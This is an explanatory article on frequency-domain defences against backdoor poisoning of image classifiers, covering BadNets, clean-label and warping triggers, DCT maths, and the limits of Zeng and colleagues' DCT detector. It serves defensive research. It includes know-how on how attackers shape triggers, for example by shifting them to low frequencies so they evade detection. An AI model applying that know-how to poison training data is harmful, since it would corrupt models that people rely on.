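# Frequency-domain defences against poisoned images: how DCT, DFT and Gaussian methods work and where they fail

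## Poisoned images and the frequency view of a picture

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Much of the research on poisoned images concerns backdoors. A backdoor is a learned link between a pattern, called the trigger, and an output the attacker chose. The model works normally on images without the trigger.

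Frequency-domain defences convert an image from pixels into frequencies, then try to detect or destroy such a pattern. Low frequencies are slow changes of brightness or colour across a picture, and high frequencies are rapid changes from one pixel to the next. The usual conversions are the discrete cosine transform (DCT) and the discrete Fourier transform (DFT). Related methods use Gaussian blur or Gaussian random noise for much the same purpose. Defences look at frequencies because many published triggers leave conspicuous high-frequency traces, as Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) observed in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*.

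### A patch in 500 images

Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as bird, frog and truck. Suppose an attacker stamps a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white square into the corner of 500 training images, 1% of the set, and changes their labels to "bird". The square covers 9 of each image's 1,024 pixels. Someone else then trains a classifier on all 50,000 images in the ordinary way.

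Training reduces the network's errors on every example, including the 500. Nothing in a photograph of a truck supports the label "bird", and the 500 images have only the square in common. So the network learns to associate the square with "bird", while also learning what real birds look like. The attacker can then add the square to almost any picture and the network will label it "bird".

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced this attack. Its best-known example is a classifier of American street signs that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note, while accuracy on ordinary signs falls by less than 1%. The attacker wants the model to keep its accuracy on the user's own validation images and to misbehave when the trigger is present. A model that meets the first goal passes routine testing, because a validation set without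 the trigger never activates the backdoor.

A backdoor attack can succeed with fewer than 500 poisoned images. When Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) reproduced the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, about 75 images (0.15% of the set) were enough. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, needed 250 for the model to misclassify more than 90% of triggered test images. These numbers do not transfer directly to other set-ups. In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), a BadNets attack that poisoned 5% of the images, ten times as many as Tran's, succeeded on 89.52% of triggered inputs. Part of the difference probably comes from the task. Tran's attack had to move images from one chosen class to another, such as planes to birds, while the 2023 attack had to move images from every class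 to one.

Most image-based defences assume the attacker in the running case, who contributes data and may know the network's architecture and training procedure, but does not run the training. Gu and colleagues considered a stronger attacker, a dishonest contractor who trains the model and may set its weights by hand. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also covers attackers who edit the weights of a published model, which may leave no clear trace in any training image. Screening the training data is useless against such edits, although checking incoming pictures might still catch the trigger. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and designs the trigger to pass it, so a defence that has not been tested against adaptive attacks has been tested only under easy conditions.

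### Correct labels, and poisons without a trigger

The 500 images in the running case are dirty-label poisons, meaning that their labels are wrong and a person who looked at them would notice. Tsipras and colleagues found some poisons of this kind using a classifier trained on only 1,024 trusted images. They ran it over a 50,000-image training set containing 100 poisons and ranked the images by how badly the classifier's prediction fitted the label. The 300 or so worst fits included about 20 of the poisons, so roughly 7% of them were poisoned, compared with 0.2% of the whole set.

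In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters only the picture and leaves the correct label in place. Stamping the square on real birds does not work well, because the network can already recognise the bird without relying on the square. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned 25% of a class this way, the attack passed 50% success for only one of the ten classes. It became effective once they also altered the poisoned pictures slightly to make the true class harder to recognise, so that the network relied on the square instead. Poisoning 75 images then gave more than 50% success on half the classes.

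Clean-label attacks need a higher poisoning rate than attacks that change labels, and still succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) compares methods with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. One established clean-label method succeeded 12% to 84% of the time, depending on the network and on how far the attacker could change each pixel (8 to 32 steps out of 255). These attacks still matter for frequency defences because they leave no wrong label to find. The evidence has to come from the pixels, which frequency methods examine, or from the trained model.

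Some poisons have no trigger. A taxonomy from NIST, the US standards institute, sorts attackers' goals by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy. A backdoor violates integrity, while flipping labels at random to lower overall accuracy violates availability. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) calls this second kind of attack indiscriminate. Tsipras and colleagues point out that such attacks work mostly on simple models, because a large network can memorise the bad examples and still do well on clean data.

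Unlearnable examples are a more recent kind of poisoned image, often made for defence. The owner of a picture collection adds faint perturbations so that nobody can train a useful model on it without permission. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), following earlier work, describes the perturbations as imperceptible shortcuts, cues so easy to learn that the network neglects the content of the pictures. According to *When Priors Backfire* (2026), the standard setting perturbs the entire training set, because a model still learns from any part left clean. A backdoor, by contrast, needs 1% of the images or less. A filter that removes one kind of poison may not affect the other, so evidence that it works on unlearnable examples doesn't show that it works on backdoors.

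### When a defender can act, and how to score the result

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, sorts defences by whether they work before, during or after training, or at inference, when the finished model receives an input. Methods that inspect or clean the images themselves work either before training, on the training set, or at inference, on each new input. At either stage, the defender can flag and drop suspicious images, or purify every image by processing it to destroy any trigger while keeping the content.

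The same error rate has different consequences during training and at inference. A screen over the training set can miss a few poisoned images without harm, as long as too few remain to install the backdoor. If roughly 75 poisoned images are enough to install it, the screen must catch more than 425 of the 500. A false alarm removes one training example. At inference, each miss is a successful attack, the attacker can try again with another picture, and a false alarm turns away a legitimate user.

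The basic measures are these:

- The **poisoning rate** is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned, 1% in the running case. Within a class it can be much higher: if all 500 images come from other classes, they make up 9% of everything labelled "bird".
- **Clean accuracy** is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.
- The **attack success rate** (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output.
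- The **detection rate** is the share of poisoned images that a detector flags, and the **false-positive rate** is the share of clean images that it flags.

Definitions of ASR differ in whether they count test images that already belong to the target class. Tsipras and colleagues exclude these images, while the formula in Abbasi and colleagues and the wording in *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) include them. With ten equal classes, an unpoisoned model with 93% accuracy would score about 10% if they are included, mostly because it classifies them correctly. It would score under 1% if they are excluded and its errors fall evenly across the classes. A residual ASR of 10% after a defence can therefore mean that the defence fully succeeded or partly failed, depending on the definition.

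A low ASR does not mean that the model is right, either. It may call the triggered truck a frog. *BackdoorBench* therefore adds robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class, and a combined score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}})+1}{2}$$

The two differences are the drops in ASR and clean accuracy that the defence causes. One test in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) used CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned. Further training on clean images cut the ASR of BadNets from 95.03% to 1.48% and clean accuracy from 91.32% to 89.96%, which gives a DER of 96.1%. DER scores can look better than they are, because a defence that changes nothing scores 50%.

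Detector scores need the same care. Zeng and colleagues report a detection rate and an overall accuracy on test sets that are half clean and half poisoned. On such a set, the false-positive rate equals 100% plus the detection rate minus twice the accuracy, so a detector with a detection rate of 98% and an accuracy of 95% has a false-positive rate of 8%. In the running case, it would catch 490 of the 500 poisons but also flag 3,960 of the 49,500 clean images, so only about one flagged image in nine would be a poison. That may be acceptable to a defender who has images to spare, but it is a lot of work for one who wants a person to check every flagged image.

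Most published tests also use poisoning rates above 1%. As late as October 2026, *TARE*, a study of the trade-offs of backdoor defences, ran its CIFAR-10 experiments at 5% and 10%. Good results at these rates may not hold at 1%, because more poison does not always make the defender's task harder, although it usually raises the ASR when there is no defence. *BackdoorBench* varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% and found that, for defences based on fine-tuning (further training on a small clean set), the remaining ASR first rose with the rate and then fell sharply. The fall is probably because a heavily poisoned model fits clean images less well, so fine-tuning changes its weights more.

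### From pixels to frequencies

A grey picture is a grid of numbers, one per pixel. A colour picture is three such grids, and the transforms usually treat each separately. The DCT expresses the grid as a weighted sum of fixed cosine patterns, from a flat field up to a fine chequerboard. For an image of N by N pixels with values f(x,y), the weight of the pattern with indices u and v, its coefficient, is

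$$C(u,v)=\sum_{x,y} f(x,y)\,c_u(x)\,c_v(y),\qquad c_k(n)=\alpha(k)\cos\!\left(\frac{k\,(n+\tfrac12)\,\pi}{N}\right)$$

Here x and y run from 0 to N − 1, and c with index k is a cosine pattern along a single row or column. Its weight α is

$$\alpha(0)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{N}},\qquad \alpha(k)=\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{N}}\ \text{ for } k>0$$

This version is the DCT-II with orthonormal weights. It also appears, in slightly different notation, in *ME* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on attacks against image generators. The index u counts half-waves across the picture in one direction, and v counts them in the other. C(0,0) is N times the average brightness. All coefficients are real numbers and can be positive or negative.

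"Orthonormal" means that every cosine pattern has length one and is at right angles to all the others. Not every paper uses this scaling. In the appendix of Zeng and colleagues' paper, the weights are half as large in each direction, so every coefficient is a quarter of its orthonormal value. This is probably a transcription error, because the weights match the scaling factors in the documentation of the software library SciPy, where the sum has an extra factor of 2. The difference doesn't affect a comparison between clean and poisoned images, since both are scaled the same way, but a numerical threshold copied from one piece of code to another might no longer be valid.

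The DFT uses complex waves instead of cosines:

$$F(u,v)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1}f(x,y)\,e^{-2\pi i(ux+vy)/N}=|F(u,v)|\,e^{i\varphi(u,v)}$$

Each coefficient has a magnitude |F|, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase φ, which sets the position of its crests. (Many programs leave out the factor 1/N.) Shifting the image sideways, with wraparound at the edge, changes only the phases of the DFT coefficients, but it changes the values of the DCT coefficients.

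Both transforms are linear, meaning the transform of a sum of two images is the sum of their transforms. A poisoned picture is the clean picture plus a change, so its coefficients are the clean picture's coefficients plus the change's. If a square replaces the pixels beneath it, the change is the square minus those pixels. Coefficients add this way when their signs and phases are included, but their magnitudes do not, because two waves can partly cancel. The sum is also only approximate once software has clipped and rounded the pixel values.

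With these weights, both transforms also conserve energy, where energy means the sum of squares:

$$\sum_{x,y}f(x,y)^2=\sum_{u,v}C(u,v)^2=\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|^2$$

Converting a picture to frequencies cannot make a trigger larger or smaller. It can only move the trigger's energy to frequencies where the picture has little. Such frequencies exist because neighbouring pixels in photographs mostly resemble each other, so a few low-frequency coefficients hold most of the energy, a property called energy compaction. Zeng and colleagues, citing older studies of natural scenes, report that energy falls on average as roughly 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the energy. This is also why a low-pass filter, which keeps the low frequencies and weakens or removes the high ones, takes away little of a normal photograph.

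### A row of eight pixels

The effect can be worked out by hand in one dimension, with N = 8 and only one of the two cosines. The first example is a row in which every pixel has the value 100. The coefficient at index 0 is √(1/8) × 800 = 282.84, and all others are zero because each remaining cosine pattern sums to zero. The energy of the pixels is 8 × 100² = 80,000, which equals 282.84² up to rounding.

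A gentle ramp of 93, 95, 97, 99, 101, 103, 105, 107 also averages 100, so the first coefficient stays the same and only the slope is new.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant row, coefficient | 282.84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ramp, coefficient | 282.84 | −12.88 | 0 | −1.35 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Ramp, energy | 80,000 | 166.01 | 0 | 1.81 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 |

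The slope adds 168 units of energy, and 98.8% of it lies at index 1, the slowest cosine. The upper four indices together hold only 0.1%, so even a small pattern that alternates between dark and light would stand out there.

The DFT spreads the energy of the same ramp across more frequencies. Leaving out the average, the slowest wave holds 65% of the energy, and the fastest, which alternates from pixel to pixel, still holds about 5%. This happens because the DFT treats the row as if it repeated forever, so 107 is followed by 93, a drop of 14. The DCT avoids this drop by treating the row as if it were mirrored at each end, so 107 is followed by 107. A defender using the DFT therefore has to allow for high-frequency energy that can come from the borders of a clean picture.

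### Whole images and JPEG blocks

"The DCT of an image" can mean a transform of the whole image or of separate blocks within it. The formula above with N = 32 transforms a whole CIFAR-10 picture and gives 1,024 coefficients, each of which depends on every pixel. JPEG, the common file format for photographs, divides the picture into blocks and transforms each one separately.

A JPEG encoder first converts red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and usually stores the colour at lower resolution. It cuts each channel into squares of 8 by 8 pixels, subtracts 128 from the values, and applies the DCT to each square with the orthonormal weights for N = 8. It then divides each of the 64 coefficients by an entry in a table and rounds the result to a whole number. This step, called quantisation, causes most of the information loss. In the JPEG standard's example table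 for brightness, the entry is 16 for the block's average and 99 for the highest frequency in both directions, so a coefficient there rounds to zero if its size is below about 50. The encoder arranges the rounded numbers roughly from low to high frequency and packs them with a lossless code. A decoder unpacks the numbers, multiplies them by the same table and reverses the transform.

A whole-image DCT spreads the energy of the 3-by-3 corner square over as many as 1,024 coefficients. In the block version, the square sits inside one block and affects only that block's 64 coefficients, so its energy is on average sixteen times as dense, and the other fifteen blocks do not change. However, the block version represents slow patterns more coarsely. A gentle wave across all 32 pixels appears mainly as a difference between the averages of neighbouring blocks, so a method that examines each block separately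 will hardly detect it.

### Spectral signatures are a different thing

"Spectral signatures", a well-known poison detector from Tran and colleagues, is named after the spectrum of a matrix, meaning its eigenvalues. It has nothing to do with the frequencies of an image.

In Tran and colleagues' method, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For every image with a given label, the defender takes the network's internal features, a list of numbers from one of the later layers, and subtracts the average for that label. The defender then finds the direction in which these lists vary most, the top singular vector, and scores each image by the square of how far it lies along that direction. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains from scratch. This should work because the network has learned to amplify the trigger, which separates poisoned images from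 clean ones in its features. When Tran and colleagues tried the procedure on raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

A DCT can be computed directly from a picture, without a trained network. The spectral signature method uses singular vectors and can be applied to data other than pictures. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models of computer code.

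## Why a hidden trigger can show up in the frequencies

The argument for frequency-domain defences has four premises:

1. Clean images hold little energy at high frequencies.
2. A trigger adds some there.
3. A defender can detect the difference, or filter it out, at a tolerable cost in false alarms and lost accuracy.
4. An attacker cannot move the trigger to other frequencies and keep it effective.

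Anyone with a set of clean and poisoned images can check the first two claims, which are about the images themselves. The third depends on the detector or filter. A defence can do without the fourth only until attackers learn about that defence. For example, the trigger in *Checkerboard* (2026) weakens when a defender deletes the high-frequency DCT coefficients, but a lower-frequency version of the trigger regains most of its strength.

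### How smooth clean pictures are

Zeng and colleagues averaged the DCT spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and of 1,000 faces from PubFig, a dataset of public figures' photographs. In both sets, the coefficients shrank quickly as frequency increased, in line with the roughly 1/f² decline in natural scenes.

"Little energy" here means little per coefficient. Each time the frequency doubles, the energy per coefficient falls to a quarter but there are about four times as many coefficients, so the total in each doubling stays roughly constant. In a 32-by-32 picture, 768 of the 1,024 coefficients have at least one index in the upper half. If energy fell exactly as 1/f² in every direction, those 768 would hold about 15% of the energy, excluding the average brightness. In a 224-by-224 picture, the same region would hold about 10%, because a larger picture has more doublings. Premise 1 is therefore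 somewhat weaker for small pictures. When Zeng and colleagues resized the PubFig faces to ten widths between 32 and 224 pixels, a simple linear classifier separated clean from triggered images well only above about 160 pixels. They attribute this to small pictures having too few high-frequency coefficients to show the traces clearly.

An average over 10,000 images also hides the exceptions. A row of eight pixels across a finely striped shirt might alternate between 95 and 105. Leaving out the average, 92% of its energy lies in the upper four DCT indices, compared with 0.1% for the gentle ramp in the earlier example. Small print, gravel, grass and fur also change rapidly from pixel to pixel. Camera noise is another exception. If each pixel has independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the noise adds σ² on average to the energy of every coefficient, and at the highest frequencies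 this may exceed what the scene contributes.

The normal amount of high-frequency content also differs between datasets. A detector that Zeng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 flagged about 63% of the clean pictures in a set of German traffic signs. The signs' hard edges and lettering may partly explain this.

### One bright pixel

Premise 2 is easiest to see for the smallest possible trigger. Suppose an attacker raises the single pixel at position (a,b) by an amount A. The change is zero everywhere else, so only one term of the double sum in the DCT formula survives:

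$$C(u,v)=A\,c_u(a)\,c_v(b)$$

This is zero only if one of the two cosines is zero, which happens when k(2n+1) is an odd multiple of N, where k is the cosine's index and n is the pixel's position. With N = 32, k would have to be a multiple of 32, but the largest index is 31, so all 1,024 coefficients change. The size of each change depends on the pixel's position, but averaged over all positions, each coefficient receives the same energy, A²/N². In the DFT, the change has magnitude A/N at every frequency, wherever the pixel is.

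In the ramp of eight pixels, adding 10 to the fourth pixel turns 99 into 109.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, energy | 80,000 | 166.01 | 0 | 1.81 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Change alone, energy | 12.50 | 0.95 | 21.34 | 7.72 | 12.50 | 17.28 | 3.66 | 24.05 |
| Ramp with change, energy | 82,012.50 | 141.83 | 21.34 | 17.01 | 12.50 | 14.10 | 3.66 | 25.05 |

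The energy in the upper four indices rises more than 300-fold, from 0.17 to 55.3. The energy at index 1 falls because the two coefficients there have opposite signs and partly cancel.

Photographs are rougher than this ramp, so the advantage can disappear. In a 32-by-32 picture whose brightness has a standard deviation of 50 levels out of 255, even the highest-frequency coefficient would have about 170 units of energy on average under an exact 1/f² law. Changing one pixel by 100 levels adds about 10 units per coefficient. A trigger that small would stand out only if the clean pictures were smoother than the law predicts, or if the detector combined evidence from many coefficients.

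### Where published triggers get their high frequencies

Zeng and colleagues examined eight triggers from earlier attacks, testing seven on CIFAR-10 and six on PubFig. Every trigger left strong high-frequency components, which also appeared in two traffic-sign datasets. Zeng and colleagues attribute these components to four causes: local patches, overlaid unrelated images, small optimised perturbations, and the way image generators enlarge pictures.

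The single-pixel argument extends to patches, since a patch is a sum of single pixels. In general, the smaller the area a pattern covers, the wider the range of frequencies it spreads across. May, Tatro and colleagues (2023) use the same reasoning in *Salient Conditional Diffusion for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks* to justify a defence that adds noise and then removes it.

The change spreads widely but unevenly across the coefficients, and the distribution depends heavily on the pattern inside the patch. The next table compares two changes to the same nine pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 picture. It groups the coefficients by whether both, one or neither of their indices lie in the lowest third of the range.

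| Change to the 3-by-3 corner | Both indices low (121 coefficients) | Both higher (441) | One of each (462) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine pixels raised equally | 83% | 0.8% | 16% |
| Pixels raised and lowered in a chequered pattern | 0.7% | 84% | 16% |

A plain white square on an even background therefore changes mostly the low frequencies and only faintly the high ones, while a chequered square does the reverse. This probably helps explain why the white BadNets square was one of the harder triggers to spot in small images. A linear classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 spectra caught 28% of images with the white square, but all of those with an optimised noise trigger.

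**Blending.** Some attacks overlay a faint second picture on the whole image. Zeng and colleagues suggest that combining two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more, but this is doubtful as a general rule. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, write a blended image in a form equivalent to (1 − m)x + mt, where x is the clean picture, t the trigger picture and m the opacity. The frequency coefficients of unrelated pictures agree in sign about as often as they disagree, so the average energy at each frequency is (1 − m)² times that of x plus m² times that of t. With m = 0.2 and two ordinary photographs, blending lowers the energy at every frequency, including the high ones, to 68% of the original.

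To raise the high frequencies at this opacity, the trigger picture would need more than nine times the high-frequency energy of the photograph beneath it. The trigger in Zeng's test was a Hello Kitty cartoon, whose hard outlines might supply that much against a smooth background. The software may instead have added the cartoon without dimming the original. Every frequency would then gain a little, and clipping the brightest pixels can create new edges. In either case, the high frequencies come from which picture was used or how it was inserted, and another attacker could choose differently.

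**Norm-bounded noise.** Other attacks compute a faint perturbation under a limit on its size. Some limit how many pixels change, which produces scattered dots and so a wide spectrum, for the same reason as a patch. Others limit the sum of squared changes. The transforms conserve energy, so a smooth perturbation can satisfy this second limit as well as a rough one. Zeng and colleagues describe the resulting noise as intrinsically high-frequency, but its roughness more likely comes from the optimisation, since they note elsewhere that following a network's gradients produces isolated spikes.

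**Upsampling.** The eighth trigger was a facial characteristic, such as a smile, which a generative adversarial network (GAN) had added to the photograph. A GAN starts from a short list of numbers and enlarges it in stages to a full picture. One way to double the size of a grid is to insert zeros between its values and then smooth the result. The zeros make the DFT spectrum repeat, so a copy of the strong low-frequency part appears at high frequencies. The smoothing weakens this copy but seldom removes it completely. Harmless generated pictures also contain this copy.

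Later comparisons mostly agree with Zeng's heatmaps. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports severe high-frequency artefacts in many triggers that attackers insert directly into the pixels, including patches, blends and simulated reflections. The paper proposes a rival attack, so its writers had an interest in the contrast. *A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a defence paper, compares each frequency band of clean images with the same band of images carrying a block of altered pixels. The largest difference was in the seventh band. The defence then adds noise to the high frequencies to imitate triggers.

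### Tints, lighting and warps

The four causes apply only to particular triggers, so premise 2 can fail for others. A slight tint, for example, adds the same amount d to every pixel of one colour channel. As with the constant row of eight pixels, this changes only C(0,0), here by Nd, unless some pixels clip. In a 32-by-32 picture, a tint of 10 levels has 102,400 units of energy, more than the 90,000 of a square that changes nine pixels by 100 levels each. A gradual change of lighting from one side to the other behaves like the ramp, with almost all of its energy at the slowest cosine. A defence that looks only at high frequencies cannot detect either change.

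A trigger can even remove high frequencies. The attack in *Stealthy Low-frequency Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reduces an image's fine detail instead of adding a pattern, and works with 1% of the training data poisoned. A test for excess high-frequency energy would miss these images, though a test for unusually low high-frequency energy might find them.

Warping is harder to classify. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the whole picture very slightly, along a smooth field of displacements, and adds no new content. Where a displaced point falls between pixels, the software takes a weighted average of the surrounding ones. Halfway between two pixels, this is their plain average, which preserves a gradual change in brightness but wipes out a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. A warped picture can therefore contain less high-frequency energy than the original.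 The difference between the two pictures is largest along edges that have moved, where it forms thin lines with plenty of high-frequency energy, but a defender has only the warped picture and so cannot compute this difference.

This may be why a frequency-based detector has difficulty with WaNet images, as *BeniFul* (2024) reports. The classifier under attack can pick up traces of warping more easily because it trains on many warped pictures with the same wrong label. Nguyen and Tran found that, with ordinary training, the classifier learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp. Neural Cleanse, a defence that tries to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model, recovered only scattered dots. The researchers had to add pictures with other warps and correct labels to make the network learn the warp itself. So warping leaves fine traces that a network can learn, even when it adds no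 high-frequency energy overall.

### Which frequencies a network learns from

A trigger's spectrum shows which frequencies contain its energy, but not which of them the network uses. Rao, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, studied this question in convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier that passes small filters over the picture. They used two attacks with visible triggers (BadNets and one that generates a different pattern for each image) and two with nearly invisible triggers (WaNet and one that hides a string of text in the picture). They separated low from high frequencies by thirds, as in the patch table above, and followed training for 200 epochs, or passes through the data.

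In the first experiment, each network received only the low or only the high frequencies of every image, clean and poisoned. Networks trained on high frequencies could memorise clean training images but classified new ones poorly. Even so, they quickly learned backdoors that worked on new images. Networks trained on low frequencies classified clean images well and learned the visible triggers, but learned the invisible ones poorly.

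The second experiment kept the whole clean image and added either the low-frequency part of the trigger's change or the middle- and high-frequency part. For BadNets, either part was enough to install the backdoor, although most of the change was at low frequencies, as expected for a plain square. For WaNet, only the middle- and high-frequency part worked. The WaNet result alone does not show that low frequencies are hard to learn from, because WaNet changes them very little.

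The third experiment addressed that problem by varying the trigger's strength. Rao and colleagues used a fixed pattern of random noise as the trigger and placed it in either the low or the high frequencies. An intensity of 0.06 gave a high attack success rate at high frequencies, while the low-frequency attack needed 0.8 and still succeeded less often. That is about 178 times as much energy per coefficient, but the low block contains fewer coefficients, so the total energy for a 32-by-32 picture is about 49 times as large.

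Rao and colleagues explain the gap by arguing that low frequencies largely determine a picture's correct label, so a trigger there has to override strong evidence. High frequencies carry less information about the label, and a small consistent change can dominate them. The explanation is plausible, but most of its support comes from training curves. The paper's "high" block also leaves out the 462 coefficients that are high in only one direction, including those that represent the sharp horizontal and vertical edges of many patches.

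If the result holds more widely, attackers who want a faint trigger have a reason to use high frequencies. Premise 2 would then be true of many attacks, even though nothing forces attackers to use those frequencies. The same experiments count against premise 4, because the low-frequency part of BadNets installed a backdoor on its own. Random noise is also a crude low-frequency trigger, so a pattern designed for low frequencies may need far less than 49 times the energy.

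## Detecting poisoned images from their DCT coefficients

Premise 3 in the argument for frequency defences is that a defender can detect a trigger's traces, or filter them out, with tolerable drawbacks. In the best-known attempt at detection, Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to separate clean from poisoned images using their DCT coefficients alone. On average, it caught 98.5% of poisoned images with triggers that were absent from its training data. But if 1% of a training set were poisoned, about 70% of the images it flagged would be clean.

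### Training on imitation poisons

A defender who doesn't know the trigger has no real poisoned images to learn from. Zeng and colleagues therefore make imitations:

1. Collect clean images that resemble the ones to be screened.
2. Copy each image and alter the copy at random. The five possible manipulations are a white rectangle, a rectangle of random colour, Gaussian noise, a shadow of random shape, and a faint overlay of another image from the same set.
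3. Apply the whole-image DCT to the originals and the copies.
4. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
5. Run the classifier on each suspect image. Drop the flagged images from the training set, or refuse them as inputs to the finished model.

The detector can be trained without labels for what the images show, because the defender already knows which ones are altered. It also works without access to the model it protects.

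For images 32 pixels wide, the classifier is a convolutional network with six convolutional layers and 292,002 parameters. Its filters compare neighbouring frequencies in the grid of coefficients. Changing a pixel adds a regular ripple to this grid, as the formula for a single bright pixel shows, and the ripple should be easiest to see where the clean image's coefficients are small. The network probably uses this ripple or a similar pattern. For face images 224 pixels wide, a linear classifier was enough because the traces are clearer in larger images.

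Zeng and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they say that the detector needs no prior knowledge of the attack. They chose the manipulations because these follow the same general methods as known attacks, and a random white rectangle closely resembles the white BadNets square. They also chose a six-layer network after comparing eight architectures on the test triggers. It caught 90.5% of the BadNets images, while a five-layer network with nearly as many parameters caught 77%. Some of the reported performance may therefore come from picking the network that happened to suit these triggers.

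### Results on three datasets

The test sets contained 20,000 images for CIFAR-10, 25,260 for GTSRB (the German traffic signs) and 2,768 for PubFig. Half of each set was clean and half carried a trigger, so the false-positive rate can be calculated with the earlier rule for balanced test sets. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, the accuracy was 94.10% and the detection rate was 90.50%, so the false-positive rate was 100 + 90.50 − 2 × 94.10 = 2.30%. The last row of the table shows false-positive rates calculated this way, and the other rows show detection rates.

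| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | PubFig |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square (BadNets) | 90.50% | 92.55% | 96.94% |
| Square computed to excite chosen neurons | 99.82% | 99.94% | 100% |
| Watermark computed the same way | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| Natural picture used as a patch | 99.61% | 95.00% | 100% |
| Blended cartoon | 96.30% | 99.43% | 100% |
| Faint optimised noise | 99.99% | 100% | not tested |
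| Scattered dots | 100% | 99.94% | not tested |
| Smile added by a GAN | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| **False-positive rate** | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The 98.5% is the mean of these 20 detection rates. An attacker uses one trigger, not all eight, so the lowest rate in each column is more informative than the mean. The white square has the lowest rate in all three columns. It resembles one of the imitations more closely than the other triggers do, but most of its energy is at low frequencies.

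Within each dataset, the false-positive rate should be the same for every trigger, because the clean half of the test does not change. The only exception is the GAN test on PubFig, where the published results imply a rate of 12.1% instead of 1.4%. Its accuracy and detection rate (93.96% and 100%) are identical to those for the watermark on GTSRB, so this may be a copying error, although the PubFig test may also have used different clean images.

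The detector flagged about one in eight clean traffic-sign images as poisoned, even though it had been trained on traffic signs. Hard edges and lettering may be the cause here too. Detectors trained on a different dataset flagged a much larger share of these images.

### The same test on raw pixels

Zeng and colleagues repeated the experiment without the DCT, and on CIFAR-10 the detector mostly failed. It caught an average of 26% of the poisoned images across the seven triggers, compared with 98% for the DCT version. It did best on images with watermarks, catching 72%, but caught none of those with scattered dots. It caught 1.38% of the BadNets images while flagging about 1.9% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance. On PubFig it caught 79% on average, but only because it also flagged about two thirds of the clean faces.

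The DCT is reversible, so the coefficients and the pixels contain exactly the same information. Training on coefficients seems to help a detector generalise from imitation triggers to real ones. A network trained on pixels may learn to recognise the rectangles and shadows in its training set and then miss a much smaller square, while one trained on coefficients is more likely to learn something that patches have in common.

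The PubFig comparison is harder to explain, because the DCT detector there was linear. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Each DCT coefficient is itself a weighted sum of pixels, so if T is the transform, f the picture and w the weights, then

$$w\cdot(Tf)=(T^{\top}w)\cdot f$$

Because the DCT is linear, any linear classifier on DCT coefficients is also a linear classifier on pixels, with different weights. If the pixel detector was also linear and the coefficients were not preprocessed, some set of pixel weights would have performed exactly as well as the DCT detector, but training did not find it. Input scale could explain this, since a few DCT coefficients are huge and most are tiny, while pixels all have a similar range. A better-trained pixel detector might close much of the gap.

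### Most alarms are false when poison is rare

In the running case, 500 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images are poisoned. With a detection rate of 96.3%, the figure for the blended cartoon, and a false-positive rate of 2.3%, the detector would flag about 480 poisoned images and 1,140 clean ones. Some 30% of its alarms would be right. In general, if p is the poisoning rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

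$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

The next table applies this formula to a training set of 50,000 images, with the same detector throughout.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the published test | 24,075 | 575 | 98% |
| 10% | 4,815 | 1,035 | 82% |
| 1%, the running case | about 480 | about 1,140 | 30% |
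| 0.15% | 72 | 1,148 | 6% |

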